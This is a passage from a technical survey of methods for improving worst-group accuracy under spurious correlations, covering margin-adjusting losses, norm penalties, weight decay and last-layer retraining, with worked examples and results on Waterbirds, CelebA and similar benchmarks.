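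A smaller Δ hurts the minority early in training. When the output is still zero, an example's effect on the network's weights is proportional to ω_g·Δ_g·σ(ι_g), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so halving Δ_g has the same effect as halving ω_g. The loss keeps ι and ω because raising either for the minority offsets this early disadvantage. In a test on a class-imbalanced CIFAR-10, a network trained with Δ alone had reached about 93% training accuracy by epoch 200, compared with 97% with ι added. After 300 epochs the two had nearly the same test accuracy, as the theory predicts.

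On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues set Δ_g to (n_g/n_max)^0.3, which makes the target margin 3.5 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. They trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs and evaluated the final model. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs, was 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with shifts alone, 75.4% with Δ alone and 76.7% with both. Group DRO reached 75.2%, and 79.9% when combined with Δ. Of the shifts and Δ, only Δ made a clear difference, given standard deviations of around 2 points.

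In their experiments with imbalanced classes, however, shifts alone did better than Δ alone on all four datasets, two versions each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The largest gap was 78.2% to 73.3%. The full loss was best, though on one dataset by only 0.01 points. It includes the others as special cases that the tuning could have chosen, and the tuning used the test images. So the theorem is a poor guide to networks whose training stops well short of its limit, as it does for many.

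### How large a margin the minority needs

In the worked example of the memorisation argument, with its 950 majority and 50 minority examples, one can calculate what Δ does. Require a margin of 1 on the majority and M on the minority. With weight s on the spurious feature and c on the core feature, the expected squared norm is

s² + c² + 95·E[max(0, 1 − s − c(1 + z))²] + 5·E[max(0, M + s − c(1 + z))²].

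Minimising it for different values of M gives:

| Required minority margin M | Spurious weight | Core weight | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.2% | 82% |
| 2.1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 2% | 53% |
| 10.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 16% | 16% |
| 19 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 20% | 12% |

Larger margins help here because the norm adds up squared corrections. Each unit of reliance on the shortcut increases the correction that every minority example needs, and the increase adds more to the norm when the correction is already large. The quarter-power rule, which gives M = 2.1 for groups in the ratio 19 to 1, sets too small a margin in this example. Margins inversely proportional to group size, M = 19, are too large, and the classifier starts to use the background as evidence against the label.

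Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, prove that margins inversely proportional to group size do work when there are far more dimensions (d) than examples (n). In their model, an example with label y and spurious attribute a has core features centred at yμ_c and spurious features centred at aμ_s, with standard Gaussian noise in all d dimensions, and the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one. Let R = ‖μ_c‖² + ‖μ_s‖² be the total signal, D = ‖μ_c‖² − ‖μ_s‖² the core feature's advantage, and τ the number of majority examples per minority example. The proof requires d to be at least of order n²·log n and of order R·n, and ‖μ_c‖² to be at least of order log n.

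For gradient descent from zero on an exponential version of the vector-scaling loss, with each Δ_g within a factor of two of the group's share of the data and with ι and ω set to balance the groups at the start,

worst-group error ≤ Q(κ·R/√d),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t and κ is a constant. If Δ is 1 for both groups then, whatever ι and ω are,

worst-group error ≥ Q(κ′·R·√(n/d)·(1/τ + D/R + a small term)).

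The first bound does not depend on the imbalance. The second approaches 1/2 when τ is large and the two signals are equally strong.

The difference comes from how much each group contributes to the weight vector. With so many dimensions, the noise vectors are long and nearly orthogonal, and every example ends up exactly at its required margin 1/Δ_g. To reach that margin, an example needs a coefficient in the weight vector roughly proportional to 1/Δ_g. Each majority example also adds μ_c + μ_s, scaled by its coefficient, and each minority example adds μ_c − μ_s. If Δ_g is proportional to group size, the two groups have the same total coefficient and the μ_s terms cancel. If Δ is the same for both groups, the majority's total is τ times the minority's, and most of μ_s remains.

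The paper illustrates the gap with n = d^(1/8) and τ = d^(5/16), but these values can't be right because they leave less than one minority example. Other choices satisfy the conditions, for example n = d^(1/4), τ = d^(0.225), R = d^(0.6) and D = 0. With these values, as d grows, the first bound goes to zero while the error with equal Δ stays above a positive constant. Simulations with 200 examples were consistent with this. They computed the limiting classifiers directly, so they test the limit but give little evidence about how long training takes to reach it.

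### Inferring the shift without group labels

The vector-scaling loss requires a group label for every training example. Two methods instead estimate a suitable shift from another network's predictions.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, start from the goal of maximising accuracy averaged equally over groups. If each input x has one spurious attribute a, the best prediction is the label y with the largest value of P(y | a, x)/P(y, a), where P(y, a) is the group's share of the data. A network learns to make this prediction if one adds ln P(y, a) to the logit of each label y during training and leaves it out at test time. With two labels y and y′, the loss on an example labelled y becomes

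log(1 + exp(f_y′ − f_y + ln(P(y′, a)/P(y, a)))).

With the true Waterbirds proportions, this subtracts ln(3,498/56), or 4.1, from the margin of a waterbird on land, and 1.7 from that of a landbird on water. It adds the same amount to the margin of a majority example on the same background.

Liu and colleagues estimate a by training a second network alongside the first, with a loss that emphasises the examples that network already classifies confidently. The second network learns mostly the shortcut, so they take its predicted class as the spurious attribute and keep a running estimate of the group shares. They also blend minority images with majority images of the same class, which they call Group MixUp. On a dataset of faces labelled young or old, where gender is the spurious attribute, minority accuracy was 56.9% with ERM, 63.2% with Group MixUp, 66.5% with the correction and 69.7% with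 both.

They also measured the smallest training margin in each group and averaged these margins separately over the majority groups and the minority groups. On Waterbirds and on coloured digits, the majority margin was larger than the minority margin under ERM and far smaller under logit correction. Logit correction only shifts the logits, and the limit theorem predicts that the effect of a shift will fade, so these networks were evidently not near the limit either. In another experiment, they trained only the last layer on a version of CIFAR-10 with class-specific image corruptions. Group-balanced accuracy was 20.8% with ERM, 23.8% with reweighting and 30.2% with logit correction. Long enough training on separable data should make all three the same, so this result also suggests that training had not come near the limit.

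*Memorisation-aware training* (MAT), which Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, proposed, takes its shift from held-out predictions. A network can't have memorised an image that it never trained on, so if it relies on backgrounds, it will tend to misclassify a held-out waterbird on land. The method works as follows:

1. Train two networks on random halves of the training data, using an existing procedure called XRM that encourages each to learn the shortcut.
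2. Take each example's prediction from the network that did not train on it.
3. Calibrate these predictions by tabulating which true labels go with which held-out predictions.
4. Add the logarithm of the calibrated probabilities to the logits of a new network during training.

If the held-out network assigns a waterbird image a calibrated probability of 2% for "waterbird", the handicap is ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. An image that the held-out network classifies correctly has little or no handicap. Unlike logit correction, MAT does not need to identify the attribute or the groups, and its only new setting is a temperature that controls how sharp the held-out predictions are.

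Bayat and colleagues list these worst-group accuracies, in per cent. None of the methods used group labels in training, but some used them on the validation set to choose settings and when to stop training.

| Method | Validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | yes | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Logit correction | yes | 90.5 | 88.1 | – | 70.3 |
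| MAT | yes | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| ERM | no | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| XRM | no | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| MAT | no | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |

Both methods do much better than ERM on the image datasets, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the shift itself. XRM uses the same held-out predictions to guess the groups, and its reported results without validation labels are about as good as MAT's on three datasets and four points better on CivilComments. MAT also stops training early, when worst-group validation accuracy no longer improves, so its shift does not have time to fade.

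### The case for equal margins

The methods so far all try to give minority examples larger margins than majority ones. Puli and colleagues instead propose giving every example the same margin. Their argument uses the dataset from their shortcut theorem, whose coordinates are the shortcut (scaled by B), the label and noise, in that order. A classifier that uses only the label coordinate gives every example the same margin. Their Theorem 2 proves the converse. If d < n and a linear classifier gives all n training examples the same margin b, then with probability 1 its weights are (0, b, 0, …, 0).

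The proof counts equations. Each training example gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights, requiring its margin to equal b. The weights (0, b, 0, …, 0) solve all of these equations, and they are the only solution when there are more examples than weights and the noise coordinates are random. The training set must also contain at least one minority example. Otherwise the shortcut is a multiple of the label, and mixtures of the shortcut and the second coordinate also solve the equations. A max-margin classifier only has to satisfy inequalities, which still allow it to put weight on the shortcut.

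When there are more dimensions than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, so another criterion is needed to choose among them. Choosing the one with the smallest norm works badly. For example, with B = 10, d = 10,000 and 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the minority, if the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, the smallest-norm classifier with all margins equal to 1 gets about 0.70 of a majority example's margin from the shortcut, 0.04 from the core feature and the rest from memorisation. It would misclassify nearly every new minority example. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal-margin classifiers are not unique in this high-dimensional case. Their evidence that the approach still works for large networks, trained with weight decay, is experimental.

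### Losses that limit the margin

An ordinary logistic loss always falls when a margin grows. Puli and colleagues use four losses, together called margin control (MARG-CTRL), that fall up to some margin and then rise, so that pushing an easy example further increases the loss. Write L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) for the logistic loss. Since the squared output f² equals m², the four are:

| Loss | Formula | Margin with the lowest loss |
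|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | L(m·(1 − σ(m/T))) | about 1.28·T |
| σ-stitch | L(m) if m ≤ u, otherwise L(2u − m) | u |
| marg-log | L(m) + λ·log(1 + m²) | about 2.65 at λ = 0.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | L(m) + λ·m² | about 1.2 at λ = 0.1 |

T, u and λ are settings to tune. (For σ-damp, the paper gives the best margin as 0.278·T, but that is the largest value of the damped margin inside L. The margin itself is then 1.28·T.)

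Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, the oldest of these, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Once a network classifies most examples well with one feature, their losses and gradients are small, so it learns other features slowly. The paper calls this gradient starvation and derives spectral decoupling's penalty on the outputs as a possible remedy. Puli and colleagues object that the derivation assumes the representations of any two different examples have the same small inner product, which does not hold in their linear dataset. The penalty still works on that dataset, and they think this is because it favors equal margins.

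With 1,000 examples from that dataset, ERM stayed below 40% test accuracy, while σ-damp reached nearly 100%. Theorem 2 covers this case because there are more examples than dimensions. A neural network trained with each of the four losses also reached 100% test accuracy on the same kind of data.

The benchmark tests compare these losses with ERM and with two other methods, Just Train Twice (JTT) and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC). Both methods train an ERM network to identify likely minority examples, then train a second network, treating those examples differently. Each cell gives two worst-group accuracies in per cent. The first is with validation group labels, and the second is without any group labels, where the experimenters chose settings by accuracy averaged over classes.

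| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

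With validation labels, the margin-control losses beat ERM on every dataset and perform about as well as the better two-stage method, except on Waterbirds, where they do clearly better. Without labels, their performance drops much less, and all four losses beat all three alternatives on every dataset. They also take no longer to train than ERM, while JTT takes two to six times as long per epoch.

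These are averages over only two seeds, and the standard deviation for ERM on CelebA is 9.4 points. The absolute numbers are also low. JTT reaches 71.7% on Waterbirds here, but Liu and colleagues list it at 85.8%, and Idrissi and colleagues did about as well with tuned ERM and no special loss. The table is therefore useful mainly for comparing methods under one tuning procedure. Because the classes are unequal in size, Puli and colleagues also gave each class its own settings, so the losses did not set a single target margin for the whole dataset.

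### Noise in the core feature and the number of examples

Whether minority examples should have larger margins or equal ones depends mostly on how noisy the core feature is. If the core feature determines the label without noise, as in the dataset of Puli and colleagues, a classifier that uses only this feature has the same margins on new examples as on training examples, so a small group needs no extra margin. If the core feature is noisy, a few dozen examples are too few to estimate how widely it varies, and a larger margin for the small group makes sense, as in the generalisation bounds.

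Requiring equal margins can increase errors on minority examples when the core feature is noisy. In the worked example, requiring a margin of exactly 1 everywhere puts a weight of about 0.75 on the spurious feature and 0.16 on the core feature. The resulting classifier gets nearly all new minority examples wrong, while the max-margin classifier gets 82% wrong. The spurious feature has no noise in this example, so it produces the same margin on all majority examples, which the core feature cannot do. More data would not help, because the best equal-margin fit relies mainly on the spurious feature even with unlimited data.

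The number of examples matters separately. With a noiseless core feature and more examples than dimensions, equal margins single out the right classifier. With more dimensions, they don't, and a larger minority margin can help even though the core feature is clean. It has to be much larger, though. For B = 10, d = 10,000 and 100 minority examples, the rough calculation used earlier for the shortcut's share now gives

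s = (1 − 2k(M − 1)/d)/(1 + 1/B² + 4k/d),

where k is the number of minority examples. The shortcut's contribution s only falls below one half once M is about 25.

Waterbirds and CelebA come fairly close to having a noiseless core feature, which favours equal margins. CivilComments probably doesn't, since Puli and colleagues note that some of its comments have ambiguous labels. The counting condition holds for the last layer of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, which has 2,048 features for 4,795 images, but not for the whole network. We can't tell from the benchmark results which aim is better, partly because both require the same first change. In the ERM networks that Liu and colleagues measured, majority examples had the larger margins, so making the minority margin either equal or larger would mean raising it relative to the majority margin.

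## Norm penalties during training

A loss function can set the margins that training aims for, while a norm penalty limits the weights that training can use to reach them. In theory, the penalty could help minority groups by discouraging memorisation of minority examples, which takes extra weight. But it could also harm these groups, because a small-scale core feature needs larger weights than a large-scale spurious feature and so incurs a larger penalty.

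### Both effects in one formula

Take a linear model with a squared loss. As before, the core feature equals the label, the spurious feature is +B or −B, and each of the n examples has a private noise direction of squared length q, through which the model can memorise it. Let c and s be the contributions of the core and spurious features to a majority example's margin. If the target margin is 1, a majority example falls short by e = 1 − c − s and a minority example by e = 1 − c + s. Memorising makes up an amount r_i of example i's shortfall. If that example has weight ω_i in the loss, training minimises

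(1/n)·Σ ω_i(e_i − r_i)² + λ(c² + s²/B² + Σ r_i²/q).

The best choice is r_i = e_i·q/(q + nλ/ω_i). Substituting this and dividing by λ leaves

c² + s²/B² + Σ e_i²/(q + nλ/ω_i).

Raising λ helps by reducing the share of each shortfall that the model memorises. But it also makes every term in the sum smaller, so fitting the data matters less than keeping c² + s²/B² small. If B is large, the spurious feature can then fit most of the data with the smallest increase in c² + s²/B².

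The weights ω_i determine which effect is stronger. They affect the result at larger λ but drop out of the formula as λ approaches zero, where reweighting loses its effect.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples are in the minority, B = 2 and q = 400. "Balanced" means that the loss gives the two groups equal total weight, so ω is 10 for minority examples and 0.53 for majority examples. The contributions are:

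| Penalty λ | ERM: core | ERM: spurious | Balanced: core | Balanced: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The model classifies new minority examples correctly when the core contribution is larger than the spurious one. Under ERM, the penalty increases the ratio of spurious to core towards 0.9·B², or 3.6. Under the balanced loss, the same penalty eventually leads the model to classify these examples correctly. At λ = 4, the ERM model memorises only 9% of each shortfall, so it misclassifies even the minority examples it trained on.

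### Strong penalties and early stopping

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found much the same pattern in deep networks. They used an L2 penalty of 1.0 on Waterbirds, as described earlier, and 0.1 on CelebA. Separately, they kept the usual penalty and stopped training after a small, fixed number of epochs. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy (%) on the training set, then on the test set.

| Dataset and loss | Usual training | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
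|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 100 / 60.0 | 35.7 / 21.3 | 7.1 / 6.7 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 100 / 76.9 | 97.5 / 84.6 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA, ERM | 99.9 / 41.1 | 40.4 / 37.8 | 14.2 / 25.0 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 100 / 41.1 | 93.4 / 86.7 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 99.9 / 65.7 | – | 78.6 / 66.0 |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 99.0 / 66.4 | – | 83.3 / 77.7 |

The strong penalty prevented memorisation that did not help on new data. On CelebA, the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group shrank from 59 points to 3 under ERM, and from 59 to 7 under group DRO. But the networks could no longer fit all the training data. ERM stopped fitting the smallest groups, since they contribute least to the average loss, while group DRO kept fitting them.

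Early stopping had a similar effect, and on Waterbirds it hurt ERM more than the penalty did. It limits the norm only indirectly, by giving the weights less time to grow. Sagawa and colleagues caution that its effects are hard to study rigorously because the group losses have not settled when training stops.

MultiNLI is again an exception. BERT normally trains without an L2 penalty on this task, and adding one left worst-group accuracy about the same or lowered it. Early stopping with group DRO, however, raised it by 11 points. If both methods worked only by keeping the norm small, both should have helped. One possible reason for the difference is that an L2 penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and therefore away from their pretrained values, whereas early stopping keeps them near those values. However, the penalty did work for the ResNet-50, which was also pretrained.

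### Choosing the strength

Strong penalties clearly hurt ERM in these experiments, but a moderate one could still help. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the penalty and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, ERM reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, between 1 and 7 points higher than with usual training. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely and found that early stopping and strong penalties made more difference to ERM.

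Both searches used group labels on the validation set. Without them, the obvious alternative is to pick the penalty with the best average accuracy. On CelebA, this would have meant choosing the strong penalty, which raised ERM's average test accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered its worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%. This agrees with the regression theory of Bombari and Mondelli, in which the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss still leaves the model relying on the spurious feature.

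### Weight decay and annotated pixels

The amount of weight decay, as practitioners call an L2 penalty on the weights, can matter more than a method designed specifically to prevent shortcuts. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, found this while studying methods that learn from annotated images. In these methods, a mask marks the irrelevant pixels of a training image, and training penalises the network's sensitivity to them. The oldest, known as "right for the right reasons" or R³, adds two terms to the classification loss:

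λ·‖mask × gradient of the output with respect to the pixels‖² + β·‖θ‖².

Ghitu and colleagues proposed a variant, R⁴, that penalises the largest such gradient over small changes to the masked pixels, not just the gradient at the original image. One version, Cert-R⁴, uses a provable upper bound on that maximum.

One of their test sets was DecoyMNIST, which adds a small grey patch to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the patch corresponds exactly to the digit's label in training but is unrelated to it at test time. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with ERM, 85.4% with R³ and 94.7% with Cert-R⁴.

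The researchers then reduced the share of training images that had masks, leaving every other setting unchanged. Accuracy hardly changed for any of the methods that used weight decay. Next, they varied weight decay too. On DecoyMNIST, the accuracy of R³ and the other older methods did not depend on the share of masks, but it fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its tuned value. Adv-R⁴, a version that searches for the largest gradient step by step, showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Weight decay did not affect the accuracy of Cert-R⁴, which they had tuned to work without it, and that accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks.

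Ghitu and colleagues conclude that in many earlier methods weight decay either produced most of the benefit or was at least indispensable. Their ERM baseline had no regularisation, so weight decay probably accounts for a large part of the 63-point gap between ERM and R³. In their main experiment on scarce masks, they reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, so the weaker penalty may partly explain why the earlier methods declined there.

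DecoyMNIST has no minority group in training, because the patch always matches the digit, so weight decay can't help by discouraging the network from memorising exceptions. A likelier explanation is that the shortcut here needs larger weights than the digit does. The patch covers few pixels, and its shade has to separate ten digits, so neighbouring shades differ little. The digit itself spans many pixels with high contrast. If this is right, the preference for large-scale features favoured the core feature here, whereas it favours the shortcut when the shortcut is an image background.

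Another reason the researchers give is that weight decay makes the network smoother, so a gradient that is small at a training image stays small nearby. But they point out that it smooths the response to core features just as much. Their results on ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which many benign cases show a coloured patch, illustrate this drawback. R³ raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0%, but average accuracy over groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%, and the network's gradients barely varied with changes to either kind of region.

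The dependence on weight decay was less clear on DecoyDERM, a harder set of skin images with larger patches. Most methods lost a little accuracy as masks became scarcer, but weight decay was still among the most important settings.

### Penalising the features

A penalty can also apply to the features that reach the last layer, leaving the weights alone. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, add two such terms to the training loss,

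λ₁·‖Φ‖_* + λ₂·‖Φ‖_F²,

where Φ is the matrix of last-layer features. Its singular values measure how strongly the features vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The nuclear norm ‖Φ‖_* is the sum of the singular values, and the squared Frobenius norm ‖Φ‖_F² is the sum of their squares.

The two terms shrink singular values in different ways. Suppose the features would have singular value σ without a penalty, and moving away from it costs half the squared distance. The new singular value is then

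max(0, σ − λ₁)/(1 + 2λ₂).

The nuclear norm penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each singular value, stopping at zero, while the Frobenius norm penalty divides each one by a fixed factor. Starting from singular values of 10, 2 and 0.5, the nuclear norm with λ₁ = 1 gives 9, 1 and 0, and the Frobenius norm with λ₂ = 0.5 gives 5, 1 and 0.25. Only the nuclear norm removes directions, and it removes the weakest first. This is useful if the weak directions are spurious but harmful if they are core.

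Wen and colleagues add the Frobenius norm because the nuclear norm alone can discard one of two useful features that are strongly correlated. Their Proposition 5.2 proves a version of this for linear regression, with penalties on the coefficients. Let two features have correlation ρ and unpenalised coefficients a < b, both positive. With an absolute-value penalty of strength λ₁, the weaker feature drops out once λ₁ reaches (1 + ρ)a. Adding a squared penalty raises this threshold to

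((1 + λ₂ − ρ²)a + λ₂ρb)/(1 + λ₂ − ρ).

For a = 0.2, b = 1, ρ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 1, the threshold goes from 0.38 to 1.03.

A spurious feature is also correlated with the core feature, so the squared penalty helps to keep the spurious feature too. In a simulation in the same paper, adding the squared penalty reduced the share of core coefficients set to zero from 49% to 35%, but it also reduced the share of spurious coefficients set to zero from 68% to 56%. The mean squared error on an unseen domain was 11.8 with both penalties and 12.8 with the absolute-value penalty alone, a small difference given standard errors of about 4.

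The paper's other theorem bounds the error of the penalised regression on data like the training data, and the bound goes to zero as the sample grows. It does not cover data where the correlation has changed. In the network version, halving all the features and doubling the last layer's weights leaves every output unchanged but lowers both penalties. The penalties therefore limit the features only in combination with weight decay on the last layer, or because training stops before this rescaling has gone far.

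Wen and colleagues tested the penalties on the benchmarks by adding them to several training methods. One method, progressive data expansion (PDE), starts on a balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 / 97.1 | 45.0 / 94.8 | 58.2 / 92.2 |
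| ERM with both penalties | 79.8 / 89.5 | 52.6 / 95.5 | 60.5 / 91.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.7 / 93.2 | 86.3 / 90.5 | 69.4 / 89.6 |
| Group DRO with both penalties | 88.8 / 92.9 | 91.4 / 92.8 | 70.5 / 79.0 |
| PDE | 90.3 / 92.4 | 91.0 / 92.0 | 71.5 / 86.3 |
| PDE with both penalties | 90.4 / 91.6 | 91.4 / 92.4 | 71.7 / 80.7 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every case, though barely for PDE. However, Wen and colleagues took the unpenalised results from earlier papers, which makes the largest gain on Waterbirds doubtful. On that dataset, ERM with only the nuclear norm, only the Frobenius norm or only weight decay on the last layer reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% to 78.9% and an average accuracy of 89% to 90%. Such different penalties are unlikely to have all lowered average accuracy from 97% to the same level. A difference in the training set-up seems more likely, in which case ERM without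 any penalty might also have reached a worst-group accuracy close to 79%.

On CelebA, ERM stayed at about 44% with either penalty alone and reached 52.6% only with both. Part of this benefit may have little to do with gender, because the penalties seem to shift accuracy from the common label to the rare one. As Wen and colleagues raised either penalty, accuracy increased for blond men and blond women and decreased for both non-blond groups. When they cut the non-blond groups to about 1% of their original size, the pattern reversed.

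### Penalising the spurious direction

If the experimenter knows the groups, a penalty can target the spurious direction and leave the core direction alone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, estimate both directions from average features. Let Δ_core be the difference between the average features of the two classes on the same background, and Δ_spur the difference between two backgrounds for the same class. Their theorem assumes that:

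- the features in each group are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ,
- Δ_core is the same on both backgrounds and Δ_spur is the same in both classes, and
- the minority groups are practically absent from training.

A last layer with weights β then puts its boundary midway between the two majority groups. Relative to that boundary, the average margin is (β·Δ_core + β·Δ_spur)/2 in a majority group and (β·Δ_core − β·Δ_spur)/2 in a minority group. The output varies around these averages with standard deviation √(βᵀΣβ). If the classifier uses the shortcut, the worst-group error is therefore

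Q((β·Δ_core − β·Δ_spur)/(2√(βᵀΣβ))),

where Q(t) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. These are the margins c + s and c − s of the four-point dataset, now divided by the noise in the output and not by the length of the weights. Doubling the weights or the features changes nothing, so the loophole in the previous method does not arise.

The SCER method adds a penalty on the spurious term and a reward for the core term to the group DRO loss. The added terms follow the theorem only loosely. They use the absolute value of each coordinate of the mean differences, which discards the signs, and the covariance of all the features together, not the covariance within groups. They also average the classes' weight vectors. With two classes, these vectors are often nearly opposite, which makes their average close to zero whichever features the classifier uses.

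Park and colleagues report that SCER reaches worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA, 76.8% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments. It beats their group DRO baseline on all four datasets, but that baseline was weak on Waterbirds, at 78.6%. The tuned group DRO of 2019 did slightly better than SCER on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, so only the CelebA result clearly improves on it.

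The benefit is more convincing where minority examples are very scarce. On ColorMNIST, a two-class set of red and green digits with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, the researchers varied how often colour matched the label in training. At 95% agreement, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with group DRO, 71.6% with either added term alone and 72.8% with both. At 99% agreement, which left 138 images in the smallest group, group DRO reached 38.7% and SCER 56.0%. When the researchers removed one minority group, group DRO reached 44.1% and SCER 59.6%. A loss based on group weights cannot raise the weight of a group that has no examples. SCER can still estimate how colour affects the features, because the other class contains both colours.

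The choice of norm mattered here. With the ordinary Euclidean norm instead of the one based on Σ, accuracy at 95% agreement was 70.0%, no better than group DRO alone.

Park and colleagues also tested Wen and colleagues' penalties on further datasets, with poor results. On MetaShift, which has photographs of cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds as the spurious attribute, worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 82.6% for ERM. On ColorMNIST at 80% agreement, it was 46.5%, compared with 73.1% for group DRO. But Park and colleagues set the strength of each penalty to 0.1 by default and searched values from 0 to 1, whereas Wen and colleagues had used at most 0.001 for the nuclear norm and 0.0001 for the Frobenius norm. Unless the two implementations scale the penalties differently, the poor results may have come from penalties that were far too strong.

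### Which gains need group labels

Group DRO and SCER need a group label for every training example. The penalties of Wen and colleagues do not need these labels when combined with ERM, but the researchers still used group labels for validation, because they stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The best ERM results with an L2 penalty depend on group labels in the same way. Ghitu and colleagues used masks, which are another kind of annotation and often take more work to produce than group labels.

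Inferred groups can sometimes replace the group labels. Park and colleagues combined SCER with an existing method that guesses the groups from a first model's errors. On ColorMNIST, average test accuracy was 72.6% with SCER and 68.2% with group DRO using the same guesses, though the standard deviations were 5.5 and 7.0 points. The guesses matched the true groups more than 95% of the time, and such close agreement is unlikely for subtler attributes.

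### Large learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that a large learning rate made networks more robust to spurious correlations across a range of datasets, architectures and optimisers, and also made them easier to compress. This approach requires neither group labels nor an explicit penalty during training. They attribute the robustness largely to confident mistakes on the minority examples during training.

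The logistic loss shows why such mistakes could help. For an example with margin m, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m). Waterbirds has 19 majority images for each minority image. If the majority margins are 0.5 and the minority margins are −0.5, the majority's total gradient magnitude is about 11 times the minority's. If the margins are 8 and −8, the minority's total is more than 150 times the majority's, and training has to correct the mistakes on the minority first.

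This mechanism depends on large outputs early in training, which a strong norm penalty would prevent. Large learning rates may therefore regularise a network by some means other than keeping the norm small. This also complicates the earlier result for ERM on Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues used a smaller learning rate with the strong penalty, and that may have caused some of the drop in worst-group accuracy.

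## Retraining or rescaling the last layer

Much of the benefit of training a whole network with norm penalties or special loss functions may lie in its last layer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with group DRO. They then froze the features of both networks and fitted new last layers on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. This brought ERM to 91.1% and group DRO to 90.0%. Across four image datasets and two text datasets, no training method designed to protect minority groups beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had new last layers.

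Weight decay followed a similar pattern on CelebA. Training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the strengths tried, about 5 points below the best, but after last-layer retraining, the network trained without it did best.

These results suggest that ERM often learns the core feature well enough but gives the spurious feature too much weight in the output. If so, one can correct this with little compute by changing only the last layer.

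### Evidence that the core feature is already there

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested ERM networks on Waterbirds images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. A ResNet-50 trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey-background ones. Another, trained without any minority images, scored 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the networks that relied on backgrounds had still learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained without them.

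The networks may also have learned these features in pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and, without training it on Waterbirds first, fitted only a last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the network had first trained on Waterbirds. For ConvNext Large, a bigger network with more pretraining data, it was 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. Results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence about what ERM itself learns. Training on the dataset itself helps somewhat more on CelebA, where the best result was 88.3% without it and 92.2% with it.

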